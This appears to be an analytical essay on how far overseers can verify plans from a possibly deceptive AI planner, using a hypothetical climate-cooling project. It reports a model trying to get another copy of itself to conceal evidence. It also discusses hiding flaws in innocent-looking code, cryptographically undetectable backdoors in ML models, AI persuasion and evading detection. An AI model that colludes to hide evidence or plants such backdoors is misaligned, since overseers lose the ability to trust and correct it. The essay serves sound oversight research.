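The evidence doesn't show that GPT-5.6 Sol was a deceptive planner pursuing its own goal. METR mainly tested the model's capabilities rather than its intentions, and thought that the wording of prompts and tasks could affect how often models cheat. It found it somewhat reassuring that the misbehaviour was open enough for OpenAI to notice and report. But it warned that far fewer visible faults in a later model could be a bad sign, because the model might have learned to avoid detection. The incidents OpenAI reported already included attempts to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence. If a planner's record suddenly improves, an overseer can't tell from the record alone whether the planner has become more honest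 or better at hiding its misbehaviour.

### Sixty-six lines of innocent code

A deceptive planner needs to hide only one flaw, so the overseer has to rule out every possible flaw. In software, that one flaw can take up very little code. In 2015, the Nuclear Threat Initiative sponsored the Underhanded C Contest, which asks for malicious code that looks innocent. Entrants had to write a program that was supposed to help inspectors tell whether a warhead contained nuclear material, with a hidden flaw that would let a country destroy fake warheads and get credit for destroying real ones.

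Åkesson won the Underhanded C contest with 66 lines of code. In NTI's *“Underhanded C” Contest Highlights Challenges For Nuclear Arms Control Verification Technologies*, the contest's founder said the code looked completely innocent but misbehaved under conditions an adversary could arrange. Entrants also had to make the flaw look like an ordinary bug. An overseer who finds such a flaw in a plan can repair it, but still doesn't know whether the planner is dishonest or made a mistake.

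*Initial Analysis of Underhanded Source Code* (Wheeler, 2020) examined how well simple defences work against 40 programs from a 2004 contest to write code that miscounts votes. The five countermeasures Wheeler picked, such as turning on compiler warnings and banning letters that look like digits, caught 30 of the programs. They would have caught one more if not for a compiler bug. Six others looked odd enough to make a reviewer suspicious, and the remaining three were neither caught nor suspicious.

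Wheeler found this encouraging, with good reason. Such a program has to do a particular wrong thing while appearing to do the right thing, and few programs do both. Deceptive planners face the same restriction. Wheeler also found that the tricks became easier to spot with practice. But he had chosen the five countermeasures after studying the programs, and the entrants hadn't been trying to get past them. Someone who knew the list could submit only programs like the last three. Wheeler suggested keeping the details of some countermeasures secret, which helps as long as the planner can't guess them.

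A flaw can be hard to find even when reviewers know it exists. For four of the entries, Wheeler found that the organisers' published explanation of the trick was wrong or misleading, or that the malicious code was missing. Many winners of a similar contest in cryptography used weaknesses so technical that he thought only specialists could review such code properly. There are no equivalent specialists to review a plan for cooling the planet, because nobody has done it.

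### Backdoors that inspection can't find

With enough time, a reviewer could in principle understand all 66 lines. But *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that a reviewer cannot find some flaws even with powerful computers, provided that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe.

In their example, a bank pays a company to train a model that approves or rejects loan applications. The company can secretly keep a key that lets it flip the model's decision on any application by changing a few insignificant details, such as the last digits of the amount. In symbols, normal training produces a classifier h that answers +1 or −1. The dishonest company produces a classifier g and a key k, along with a procedure A that turns any application x into a very similar one:

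x′ = A(x, k), with g(x′) = −g(x).

The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm without the key can tell g from h noticeably better than by guessing. What the company needs for this depends on what the bank can see:

- If the bank can only submit applications and read the decisions, the company can put a backdoor into any model. The method uses digital signatures, which anyone can verify but only the holder of a key can produce. Without the key, the bank has no feasible way to find even one application on which the two models differ.
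- If the bank can also read the model's weights and training data, the proof covers only two fairly simple training methods. The company follows the method faithfully on the agreed data but tampers with the random numbers it starts from. The proof for one method assumes that certain lattice problems (about regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard, and the other relies on a problem about hidden patterns in random graphs.

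The theorem therefore doesn't show that every large language model could hide a backdoor from someone who reads its weights, and it isn't about plans. It also assumes that the attacker controls training. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that an attacker who can influence training only through the labels on examples can't get this kind of secrecy. If training can learn the trigger rule from labelled examples, a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and recover the rule. The defender still has to get those examples, which may be difficult when the trigger is rare.

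A planner that supplies finished components isn't limited to labels. Suppose a cooling design includes a trained model that reads satellite data and decides when to stop the flights. Testing the model on decades of past data couldn't rule out that some faint pattern in the satellite readings would make it keep the aircraft flying. The government could train the model itself, or supply the random numbers used in training. It wants the planner for its expertise, though, and Goldwasser and colleagues point out that a company's expertise is much harder to check than whether it followed a standard training method.

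People can sometimes remove a backdoor without finding it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a program that adds numbers but gets a random 15% of sums wrong. Suppose only the last two digits count, and someone wants 17 + 25. He picks a random number, such as 40, and has the program work out 17 + 40 = 57, then 25 − 40 = 85, then 57 + 85 = 42. Repeating this with other random numbers and taking the most common answer almost certainly gives the right sum, even if the program always gets 17 + 25 wrong.

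This works because addition has a simple structure. The 2024 paper extends the method to some other cases, including quantities close to a weighted sum of the inputs. If cooling depended on tonnage and altitude in that way, the government could ask about many random designs and use the answers to work out the result for the one it cared about. This would defeat a planner that lied only about that design. No formula of this kind is known for whether a neighbouring country will tolerate the flights.

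### Nothing hidden, and still a surprise

A planner may not need to hide anything, as Yudkowsky's air conditioner example shows (item 36 of his list on the MIRI site). An air conditioner heats a fluid by compressing it, releases the heat outdoors, and then cools the fluid by letting it expand indoors. A medieval craftsman could copy every pipe from the drawing and still not expect cold air, because he wouldn't know the physics.

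An honest planner could explain the physics that makes an air conditioner cool a room. Because air conditioners also dry the air, a deceptive planner could present the machine as a dryer and explain that part correctly. A reader who carefully checked the explanation would find no mistakes and have no reason to ask about the temperature. Similarly, a cooling design could list its particles and every impurity in them, yet have a large effect through a reaction that no chemist has studied.

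This possibility is more worrying in complicated fields that people understand poorly, where Yudkowsky expects surprises. He allows that a superintelligence might be unable to beat a person at something as simple as tic-tac-toe, where people know all the rules. A flight schedule is closer to tic-tac-toe than a plan to cool the planet, which involves chemistry and politics. The example shows that full disclosure isn't enough for safety, but not how often a fully disclosed plan would contain such a surprise.

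Yudkowsky's main concern in item 36 is the human mind. People don't fully understand why they see optical illusions or respond to hypnosis, so they might not understand why a piece of text had changed their minds.

### The plan as a message

Showing an overseer a plan can have effects even if nobody carries it out. The overseer may trust the planner more, give it more resources or stop looking at alternatives.

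A system that merely searches for good plans needn't be manipulative. A planner is trying to influence the reader only if it ranks plans by what would happen if people read them. Approval training makes this distinction harder to maintain, because an overseer who rewards one plan over another also rewards whatever in the text persuaded him, whether or not it was true. He can penalise only the manipulation he notices.

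*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on how persuasive AI systems already are, covering 18,978 text conversations. In the first, people rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with a persuader and rated it again. The AI systems shifted their ratings 4.6 points further than elite debaters did, although the debaters had chosen the issues and prepared for hours. In another, people could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. Talking to an AI raised donations by 21 pence on average, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers.

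The AI systems seem to have won mainly by writing more. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. An AI limited to human length and speed did no better than debaters with extra coaching. People also seemed largely unable to tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. The share of false claims in a conversation barely correlated (0.05) with their feeling that the other side had made things up.

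The effect on opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people whom Hackenburg and colleagues contacted again five to ten months later, but that wouldn't help if the government signed the contract in the first week. However, the participants were online volunteers who discussed politics for about 15 minutes, and scientists with months to examine a design may be harder to persuade. The AI systems were also instructed to persuade, so the experiments show what such systems can do when asked but don't show how often a planner would try to persuade people without being asked.

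### What the defences cost

The simplest defence is to reject every plan that reviewers don't understand. This would have helped in some of these cases, since the approval-trained programs were harder to read than the earlier ones, and six of the vote-counting programs that escaped the other measures looked suspicious. But it can also reject good plans. If 10 of the thousand cooling designs are good, the check passes nine of them, and reviewers understand a third of those, only three are left. If the good designs work because of something people don't yet know, reviewers may reject all of them.

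Losing some good designs is worthwhile if the rule removes a larger share of the bad plans. An honest planner's errors may well be more common in obscure designs. But if a deceptive planner's plans only seem clear, like the 66-line program or the air dryer, the rule could make the government reject good designs while stopping few bad ones.

The government can ask for simpler plans, which have fewer places to hide a flaw and which more people can check. It might insist on one well-studied material and one type of aircraft, but get only half the cooling that the planner promises from a complicated design. Each request for a new version also gives a deceptive planner another chance to fool the reviewers. If it has a 10% chance each time, it has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten versions.

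Slowing the planner down would take surprisingly little labor. At the pace of the restricted AI in the persuasion experiments, about 51 words every 92 seconds, a design of 300,000 words would take 150 hours to deliver. Receiving all thousand designs would occupy 75 people for a year. Reviewers could still be persuaded, since the coached debaters also changed people's minds at that speed.

Training a planner to be honest doesn't itself rule out any plans, and the results from training scored on true correctness suggest that it can work where people know the answers. Nobody knows the answers for untried cooling designs, so the training would have to use other tasks, and the honesty would have to carry over to these designs. Yudkowsky doubts that it would, because training has to happen where failures are harmless, and a system may start to deceive only once it is capable enough to benefit.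 Even if the training succeeds, an honest planner will often say that it doesn't know how a design would turn out. A government that accepts only confident forecasts would then lose most of its options for an unprecedented project.

METR credited OpenAI for not training its model against its *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, because such training could teach the model to conceal its intentions. For the same reason, an overseer has to discard any plan whose reasoning shows an intention to mislead. Training the planner until its reasoning looks clean might only make the next attempt harder to catch.

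## What can be learned before a plan is carried out

An overseer can check a plan without relying on what the planner writes. The government can ask its own experts what a cooling design would do, run the design on a climate model, build one of the nozzles, or release a little of the material and observe the effects. Each check usually costs more than the one before and involves more of the real world. None shows the whole outcome, and only a few fields have good measurements of how much these checks leave out.

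### Opinions before and after the work

An expert who reads a plan has to infer what the text leaves out from experience with similar plans. This works well for ordinary bridges, but it is harder to know how well it works for new ideas, because people mostly carry out the ideas experts liked and never learn what the rejected ones would have done.

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, had people carry out research ideas regardless of their scores. The ideas were new ways of prompting language models, some written by human researchers and the others by an AI system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Experts had rated each idea from 1 to 10 in an earlier study. In the new study, 43 researchers each received a random idea from a topic they had chosen, spent 103 hours on average carrying it out, and wrote a short paper about the results. A panel of 58 experts then rated the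 papers without knowing where the ideas came from.

| Ideas | Effectiveness, before | Effectiveness, after | Overall, before | Overall, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 from humans | 4.8 | 4.8 | 4.6 | 4.0 |
| 24 from AI | 6.0 | 4.1 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The AI ideas were rated higher at first but lower by the end. With so few projects, the final difference could be due to chance, but chance doesn't easily explain why the AI ideas' ratings fell so much further. The reviewers had overrated the AI ideas as a group. This is different from the optimizer's curse, because nobody had picked these ideas for their high scores. A government that picks the highest-scoring design from an AI planner could suffer from both problems.

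For choosing among plans, it matters more whether the ideas that looked best turned out best. The correlation between overall scores before and after the ideas were carried out was 0.16 for the human ideas and −0.09 for the AI ideas, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The true correlation could easily lie anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.6 for the human ideas and from −0.5 to 0.3 for the AI ideas, so the early scores could still be moderately useful. The later scores are also opinions, from four or five reviewers per project, and random disagreement among reviewers pushes a correlation towards zero.

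The reviewers' comments help explain the drop. Before execution, many reviewers assumed that the method would work, and one said the result was "pretty hard to predict". After execution, reviewers looked at the actual performance and also complained about missing comparisons with older methods and high computing costs, which the first reviewers had almost entirely overlooked. Some of those problems must have been visible in the original proposals, so a checklist might have caught them without any experiment. One AI proposal also relied on a dataset that doesn't exist.

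The people carrying out the ideas changed some details. For example, six AI ideas called for human judges, but the researchers used automatic scoring to save time and money. Si and colleagues still found the same gap when they left out those six. All the ideas were about prompting, and none took more than three months, so it is hard to say how large the gap would be for bigger projects.

### Predicting which of two ideas will win

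Experts can struggle to predict even which of two research ideas will score higher on a set of tests. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025), the majority vote of five experts was right on 48.9% of 45 pairs, slightly below the 50% expected from guessing. Each expert spent only about nine minutes on a pair, so months of study might help.

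An AI system did better, getting 64.4% of the same pairs right. It combined a version of GPT-4.1 trained on 6,000 past comparisons with a tool for finding relevant papers. On a larger set of 1,585 pairs, it was right 77% of the time. The hardest test was a set of 33 comparisons from unpublished projects, and it got 21 right. Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time, so this result is only weak evidence that the system can beat chance on unpublished work.

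Without the past comparisons, GPT-4.1 and the other leading models that Wen and colleagues tried did about as well as guessing. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) also found that smaller models trained on past results could match or beat leading models. Nobody can train a forecaster this way for cooling designs, because there are no past results.

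Newer models can make useful forecasts without such training. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, had five models predict how 269 changes to machine-learning programs would affect the programs' scores. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, correctly predicted whether the score would rise or fall for 82% of the changes. Its predictions had an R² of 0.49, meaning that they shared about half their variation with the actual results. If predictions and results are normally distributed, picking the idea with the highest prediction brings on average

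√R² = √0.49 = 70%

of the gain from the best idea. By the same formula, a reviewer whose scores have a correlation of 0.16 with the results would get 16%.

When changes were large, all five models predicted smaller changes than occurred. For a change of 2 standard deviations, Opus 5.5 typically predicted about 1.2. An uncertain forecaster should predict less extreme results, just as Smith and Winkler's correction shrinks an uncertain score, though Bansal and colleagues call this underestimation. When Opus 5.5 predicted a change of 1 standard deviation, the fitted results imply an average change of about 0.8 (0.49 / 0.61, where 0.61 is the slope of its predictions against the results), so its predictions were slightly too extreme.

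A forecaster's accuracy on one task may be a poor guide to its accuracy on the next. GPT-6 Astra had an R² of 0.81 on one of the eight tasks and 0.02 on another. All eight tasks came from past public competitions, so they were much more familiar than a task like cooling a planet.

Some results are also partly random. *TasteVal* (2026) estimated the effect of this randomness by running each of 24 machine-learning experiments nine times with different random settings. Even an ideal forecaster would have had an error of at least 0.211, compared with 0.561 for someone who always guessed the best score so far. A cooling forecast has a similar limit, because nobody can predict the weather years ahead.

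### AI-designed proteins, from computer to laboratory

A simulation shows what a plan would lead to if the simulation's assumptions are right. It can cover thousands of plans and situations that nobody could try, but it can't account for causes its builders left out. People can trust it more once its predictions have matched many real results.

Protein design, the field of Yudkowsky's cancer-cure example, allows many such comparisons. Laboratories now regularly make and measure AI-designed proteins. Many are *binders*, meant to attach to a particular target molecule, as most antibody drugs for cancer do. According to *Design Trade-Offs between Target Binding and Self-Association*, success rates with older methods were generally below 1% or 0.01%, depending on the target.

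*Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026) reports much higher rates for two of Anthropic's models. The models chose their own design tools and delivered 30 ranked designs per target in each run. Two outside laboratories measured the results without knowing the rankings. These outside measurements matter because Shanehsazzadeh works for Anthropic. One of the laboratories, Adaptyv, published its own account.

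Binding is an early stage in making a drug. In *Validation and analysis of 12,000 AI-driven CAR-T designs*, Kosonocky, Abel and colleagues tested a later stage. Teams from 42 countries designed binders for immune cells that doctors could use against cancer, and the researchers looked for designs that made the cells multiply in response to the target.

| Stage | Designs that succeeded | Source |
|---|---|---|
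| The laboratory could produce the protein | 95% | Adaptyv |
| It bound its target | 354 of 1,320 (27%) | Shanehsazzadeh |
| It bound tightly, with a dissociation constant below 10 nanomolar | 90 of 1,320 (7%) | Shanehsazzadeh |
| It worked in immune cells (different designs and target) | 707 of 12,000 (6%) | Kosonocky and colleagues |

The last row covers different proteins, so it doesn't continue the others. The best team in that competition succeeded with 38.4% of its designs and the worst with 0.6%. A protein that binds perfectly can still fail at any of the further stages Adaptyv lists for the Claude designs, which include manufacturing, tests in realistic tissue, and evidence of safety and benefit in patients.

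The models ranked their designs mainly by scores from structure-prediction programs, which simulate how a protein folds and fits its target. The scores helped: in the three main sets of runs, 49% of the top-ranked designs bound, compared with 28% of all designs. But the number that bound ranged from 72 of 90 designs for one target to none of 90 for another. The scores did little to predict these differences. The three worst targets had median scores between 0.68 and 0.70, while two much more successful targets had median scores of 0.72.

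Designs for the same target also tended to fail together. Among the top five designs in each ranking, 44% bound. If they had succeeded independently, at least one of the five would have bound in about 94% of the rankings, but at least one did in only 27 of 41 (66%). A thousand cooling designs from one planner could also share a failure, which would make testing five of them less reassuring than it seems.

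*ProteoCraft* (2026) reports that 29 of 35 designs bound one target, but only 4 of the 9 designs that the laboratory could produce for another target bound it. *Evaluating zero‐shot prediction of monomeric protein design success* (Garcia, Dixit and Rocklin, 2026) tested prediction programs on 614 older designs and found that the programs separated successes from failures only moderately well. *Fast and Ultra-Capable Protein Design* acknowledges that a filter it adapted has a high rate of false passes. *ProtDBench* (2026) found that how well design methods appear to perform depends on the filtering rules and success criteria used.

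Programs that score protein designs have been corrected against real results far more than any model of a plan to cool the climate. *Predicting Experimental Success in De Novo Binder Design* analysed 3,766 designs that laboratories had already tested, and Shanehsazzadeh used such results to choose the scoring method beforehand. Half of the top-ranked designs still failed. That is an excellent result for a protein designer, who can discard the failures and test another batch next month, but the government can't discard the climate and start again if its cooling plan fails.

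### Small models of large things

A prototype shows how a real part behaves in conditions the tester chose. It can miss problems that appear only when the part works with others, or in conditions nobody thought to try. A partial trial runs the whole plan, but with less material, for less time or in one place. It can reveal causes that no simulation included, but it misses effects that appear only at full scale or after a longer time.

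If one aircraft reaches the right altitude with a full load, others built the same way probably will too. Results are less likely to carry over between sizes when different causes matter at each size. For example, doubling every dimension of a beam makes its cross-section four times as large but its weight eight times as great. A small model of a bridge can therefore stand even if the full-size bridge would collapse under its own weight.

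Engineers can often correct for size if they know which quantities matter. Air flows around a model aircraft in the same pattern as around the real one if both have the same Reynolds number, which is

Re = (air density × speed × length) / viscosity,

as long as the air isn't moving fast enough for its compression to matter. A model one-tenth as long needs ten times the speed in ordinary air. If the real aircraft flies at 100 metres per second, the model needs 1,000, which is about three times the speed of sound, so the air would behave quite differently. Engineers can use cold or pressurised air instead. They know to do this because they understand air flow well and have compared many models with real aircraft.

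Particles in the stratosphere present a harder version of the problem. Particles clump when they collide, and the rate of collisions grows with the square of their density. If n is the number of particles in a given volume, then in the simplest case

dn/dt = −Kn²,

where K is a constant, and clumping halves the number of particles in a time of 1/(Kn). Suppose this takes six months at full scale. In a trial with one-hundredth of the density it would take fifty years, but the particles fall out within two. The trial would show almost no clumping, and the full program could still produce large particles that fall out early and reflect less light.

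A laboratory could test the clumping by filling a chamber with particles at full density. But the chamber has walls and no stratospheric winds, and it can't reproduce a whole planet's chemistry. The government would have to combine the results from the chamber and the trial using a simulation, which would have to be right about how they fit together.

Political reactions don't follow any known scaling law. A neighbouring country might ignore one test flight but object to the thousandth, or object to the first because it expects a thousand more. Governments' reactions to a small trial are useful evidence if they would react to the full program for the same reasons.

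### Which designs to test first

Even a weak forecast can help people decide which plans are worth an expensive test. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) studies how forecasts could help AI research systems spend a limited budget on the most promising experiments.

The economist Martin Weitzman worked out the best order for such tests in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (1979). He imagined a row of closed boxes. The searcher knows how much each box costs to open and how likely it is to contain various prizes. He can open as many boxes as he likes but can keep only one prize. Ignoring delays, each box has a *reservation value* z that satisfies

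c = E[max(X − z, 0)],

where c is the cost of opening the box and X is the unknown prize. If the searcher already had a prize worth exactly z, opening the box would be just barely worth its cost. Weitzman proved that the searcher should open the boxes in order of their reservation values, highest first, and stop once his best prize is worth at least as much as the reservation value of every box left.

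Suppose the government may carry out only a design that it has tested, and has these three to choose from:

| Design | Possible values | Cost of the test | Average value | Reservation value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 or 70, equally likely | 5 | 60 | 60 |
| B | 10 or 90, equally likely | 12 | 50 | 66 |
| C | 150 with a 20% chance, otherwise 0 | 10 | 30 | 100 |

For design C, 0.2 × (150 − 100) = 10, which is the cost of its test. The government should test C first, then B, then A, the reverse of their order by average value. C comes first because its test might reveal something very good, and if it doesn't, the government can move on. It should stop testing if C turns out to be worth 150 or B turns out to be worth 90. This policy brings 68.4 on average after paying for the tests, while testing only A would bring 55.

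The advantage disappears when a test is as large as the project. Suppose the only way to test C is to carry it out, at a cost of 40. On average C is worth only 30, so it goes from first place to not being worth testing at all. The problem is worse if the bad result isn't 0 but a disaster worth −200. A laboratory test could reveal this in time for the government to reject the design. A full-scale test would cause the disaster, so its average result would be

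0.2 × 150 + 0.8 × (−200) = −130

before counting the cost.

Weitzman's proof also requires that opening one box reveals nothing about the others and does not change them. Neither condition holds for cooling designs tried at full scale. A failure could mean that the government's predictions for all thousand designs are wrong, because they came from the same climate model. The first design would also change the atmosphere in which any second design would have to work.

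### Testing a change to the sky

Climate scientists have argued about how large a test of cooling the planet with droplets in the stratosphere would have to be. In *A Test for Geoengineering?* (2010), Alan Robock and colleagues claimed that nobody can test the method without using it at full scale. They accepted that a small experiment could show how the first droplets form. But in a real program, aircraft would keep adding material to an existing cloud, which makes its droplets grow, and nobody can keep such a cloud in one place. They also argued that natural weather changes would hide the climate's response unless the cooling was strong and lasted about ten years. A test on that scale could disrupt food production for many people.

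*Can We Test Geoengineering?* (MacMynowski et al., 2011) argues that a weaker or shorter test can still estimate the climate's response, but less precisely. The government then has to decide how much precision it needs.

A simple calculation shows why the answer depends on what the government wants to measure. Suppose it compares n years of flights with n years without them. If a quantity naturally varies from year to year with standard deviation σ, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of σ√(2/n). For an effect of size d to be twice the standard error, the flights have to last

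n = 8σ² / d²

years. The table uses invented but fairly realistic figures.

| What the test measures | Effect | Natural variation per year | Years of flights needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global temperature at full scale | 1 °C | 0.1 °C | Less than 1 |
| Global temperature at one-tenth scale | 0.1 °C | 0.1 °C | 8 |
| Rainfall in one region at full scale | 10% | 20% | 32 |
| Rainfall in one region at one-tenth scale | 1% | 20% | 3,200 |

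On these figures, the government could learn something about temperature from a smaller test, as MacMynowski and colleagues argue. But Robock and colleagues are right about the effects that might matter most to a farmer, because even at full scale it could take a generation to find out that a region had lost a tenth of its rain.

The calculation is too optimistic about temperature because it assumes that the climate responds at once. Oceans take decades to cool fully, so a short test would miss part of the response. The calculation also assumes that effects at one-tenth scale are one-tenth as large, which is doubtful because of how the droplets grow.

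Volcanic eruptions provide some evidence without an experiment. The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo cooled the planet by about half a degree for a year or so, and scientists have used it to check their models. But the eruption put nearly all its gas into the stratosphere at once, so it showed little about adding new material to an existing cloud year after year, or about how the oceans respond to decades of cooling.

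### Whether the planner needs experiments at all

A planner far more capable than people might be able to work out a plan's outcome from data that people already have. The best-known argument about this concerns *nanomachines*, machines the size of molecules. In 2008, Yudkowsky described a scenario in which an AI works out which DNA sequences produce proteins with the functions it needs, without testing the proteins before anyone mixes them. It orders the DNA from online laboratories and gets someone to mix the contents of the vials, either by paying or by tricking them. The proteins form a primitive machine that follows instructions, and the AI uses it to build better ones.

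One critic answered that the necessary data don't exist. Physicists need accelerators to learn how matter behaves at high energies, because ordinary observations contain almost no trace of it. He thought anyone designing a new kind of molecular machinery would likewise have to measure its particular molecules, use the results to improve the design, and repeat. He added that predicting a protein's shape isn't enough to establish what it does.

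A defender of the scenario replied that someone in the 1500s might have said the same about learning what the Sun is made of, since nobody could go there for a sample. Scientists later worked it out from sunlight. The AI could also avoid molecules whose behaviour is hard to predict, because it needs only one design that works. He leaned towards thinking a superintelligence could do it, but wouldn't have bet at even odds either way.

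The disagreement is partly about computation. The laws that govern molecules are well known, so in principle their behaviour can be calculated without new experiments. But an exact quantum description of n interacting parts with two states each can require 2^n numbers. For 300 parts, that is more than the number of atoms in the visible universe. Chemists use approximations that work well for many molecules and badly for others. A superintelligence would probably have better ones, but nobody knows how much better, or whether it could tell in advance where they fail.

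The Claude models produced protein binders for 14 of 15 targets without first receiving laboratory results on their own designs. This suggests that present AI systems can sometimes succeed at a new molecule on the first attempt. But the models relied on programs trained on decades of human measurements, and they couldn't tell which designs would work.

Suppose a machine needs ten different proteins, and each works 49% of the time, like the top-ranked designs. The chance that all ten work is 0.49^10, or about 1 in 1,250. Including five versions of each protein raises the chance for each part to 66%, going by the rankings, but the chance for all ten is still only about 1.5%. For a 90% chance overall, each part would have to work about 99% of the time. These figures count only binding, not whether the parts work together. They suggest that the systems in these tests couldn't build such a machine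 at the first attempt, but they don't put a limit on what a superintelligence could do.

The engineer K. Eric Drexler, who popularised the idea of molecular nanotechnology, argued that people can learn a lot about machines they can't yet build. He called this *exploratory engineering*. It relies on known physics and on designs that are easy to analyse, with margins wide enough that the uncertain details don't matter. If a part has to withstand a force of 1 and estimates of its strength could be wrong by a factor of 3, a design with an estimated strength of 5 should be safe. Similarly, plumbers can make sure that water comes out of a tap without predicting every swirl in the pipe.

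Exploratory engineering can make a strong case that a certain kind of machine is possible. It is much weaker evidence that a particular detailed design will work, or that anyone can find a way to build it. Wide safety margins also help most when more is always better. Engineers can make a part five times stronger than necessary, but cooling the planet five times more than intended would be catastrophic.

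A planner that can work out everything from existing data might know the outcome while the overseer has only its word for it. If the planner needs experiments, the overseer can look at the results too. The government could run the experiments in its own laboratories and have the planner write down its predictions first. It could also copy the precautions in the protein project, where the laboratories received the designs in shuffled order and didn't know which ones the AI preferred. The measurements could still be wrong. In that project, the two laboratories' original results disagreed on 11% of the designs that both measured.

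A planner that needs experiments can still be dangerous. It might need far fewer than people would, or run them where nobody is watching. It could also build them into the plan. For example, a cooling design might have the aircraft measure the sky every week and adjust the next release without further advice from the planner. That could make the design much more likely to succeed, but the government would see the results only after it had started cooling the planet.

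## Plans that allow only one attempt

A government that finds a fault after the flights have begun may still be able to stop them and repair the damage. The harm a mistake does therefore depends on how hard the plan is to undo. An *irreversible plan* is one whose bad results people can't undo without unacceptable losses. Most plans are partly reversible.

Some mistakes can be undone with enough money. Montreal, for example, took thirty years to pay off its debt from hosting the 1976 Olympics. But nobody has found a way to get rid of the cane toads in Australia. Officials released them in Queensland in 1935 to eat the beetles in its sugar cane, and they spread across the north of the country.

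Harm can also appear very late. Around 1930, companies began selling chlorofluorocarbons, gases used in refrigerators and later in spray cans. Chemists didn't work out until 1974 that these gases could destroy the ozone layer, which shields living things from ultraviolet light. Countries agreed in 1987 to cut the use of these gases, but scientists expect the ozone hole over Antarctica to last until about the 2060s.

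People could at least respond to the toads and the gases. The worst plans leave nobody able to correct them, because everyone is dead or because whoever controls the results refuses to change them. A cooling program that only one air force can run would be physically easy to stop, but other countries might be unable to make that air force stop.

A plan can also become harder to undo as it goes on. If the government ends the flights in the first year, the particles fall out within two years and little has changed. But if the program offsets another 0.05 °C of warming each year, it will offset a full degree after twenty years, and much of that warming would return within about a decade if the flights stopped. Farmers would then have far less time to adapt than if nobody had cooled the planet.

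### The first critical try

Yudkowsky thinks the lack of second chances is the main reason advanced AI is so dangerous. In item 3 of his list on MIRI's site, he argues that people have to get an AI system's goals right on the "first critical try", meaning the first time they run a system that would kill everyone if its goals were wrong. People can learn from mistakes with weaker systems before then, but nobody would survive to learn from a mistake on that try. He thinks that with unlimited retries, people would find out within a hundred years which ideas work.

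The distinction between critical and ordinary attempts is useful for other plans too. If the government crashes a prototype aircraft or ruins a batch of particles, it can try again. Its first critical attempt is the first step whose failure it couldn't correct, and in a well-designed project that step may come late or not at all.

In his 2022 reply to Yudkowsky's list, Christiano agreed that people have to get the first critical try right, but disagreed that they can learn little from experiments and failures before it. Aircraft companies, for example, learn by running the engines on the ground, taxiing along the runway and making short flights with a test pilot before they carry any passengers. A failure at one of these steps usually does much less harm than a failure with 300 people on board.

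Yudkowsky answers in item 13 that some problems don't appear at the earlier steps. Developers can't practice catching deception on an AI system that is too weak to deceive them. He allows that people could try to produce such problems early in a laboratory, but they would have to foresee all the really dangerous ones, and their solutions would have to keep working on stronger systems. Particles that clump only at full density pose the same difficulty for the cooling project.

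Dividing a plan into steps also doesn't help if a small step can have the full effect. Releasing fewer toads in 1935 would probably have only delayed the result, because toads breed. Putting a hundredth of the planned particles into the stratosphere has a smaller physical effect, but even a single test flight might start a conflict that lasts longer than the particles stay in the air.

Most projects can be divided into recoverable steps, but a particular project may not be one of them. For each step, the overseer has to ask what would happen if it failed, and whether he would find out before starting the next one.

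### What waiting is worth

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that anyone considering an irreversible project, such as building on wild land, should count the loss of future choices against it. Claude Henry published a similar result the same year. Both arguments apply even to people who don't mind risk. Waiting has what economists call *option value*, because new information may arrive and people can use it only if they haven't already committed themselves.

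Suppose a cooling design has an 80% chance of being worth 100 and a 20% chance of being worth −200, while doing nothing is worth 0. Acting now is worth on average

0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × (−200) = 40.

Now suppose a study costing 10 would reveal whether the design is good. The government would then go ahead only if the answer was yes, so waiting for the study is worth

0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 0 − 10 = 70.

A government that only noticed that 40 is more than 0 would go ahead at once and be 30 worse off on average. It should be willing to pay up to 40 for the study.

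If only execution can show whether the design is good, the government gains nothing by waiting, because it will know no more next year than it does now. It can still benefit from first carrying out a part of the plan whose failure it could recover from. Suppose it carries out a tenth of the program, which brings a tenth of the gain or loss, and then decides whether to continue.

| What the government does | Average value |
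|---|---|
| Carries out the whole design now | 40 |
| Pays 10 for a study that settles the question | 70 |
| Carries out a tenth, which settles the question | 76 |
| Carries out a tenth, which exposes half of bad designs | 58 |
| Carries out a tenth, which does all the damage if the design is bad | 40 |

Starting with a tenth is slightly better than the study because the government gets some of the benefit while it learns. Even a trial that exposes only half of bad designs is worth having. But the advantage disappears if the first tenth does all the damage, or if the harm takes twenty years to show and the government decides after two.

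### Do projects in stages do better?

Bent Flyvbjerg, a researcher who studies large projects, has collected data on more than 16,000 of them. In *How Big Things Get Done* (2023), he and Dan Gardner report that only about 0.5% met their targets for cost, time and benefits. The average cost overrun varies greatly with the type of project:

| Type of project | Average cost overrun |
|---|---|
| Solar power | 1% |
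| Wind power | 13% |
| Roads | 16% |
| Rail | 39% |
| Hydroelectric dams | 75% |
| Nuclear power | 120% |
| Olympic Games | 157% |

Flyvbjerg thinks modularity explains much of this. A solar farm consists of thousands of nearly identical panels, so builders who make a mistake on the first few can correct it on the rest. A half-finished nuclear plant produces no electricity, and its builders may never build another one like it. Olympic hosts usually have no recent experience of running the Games, and they can't postpone the opening ceremony to learn more.

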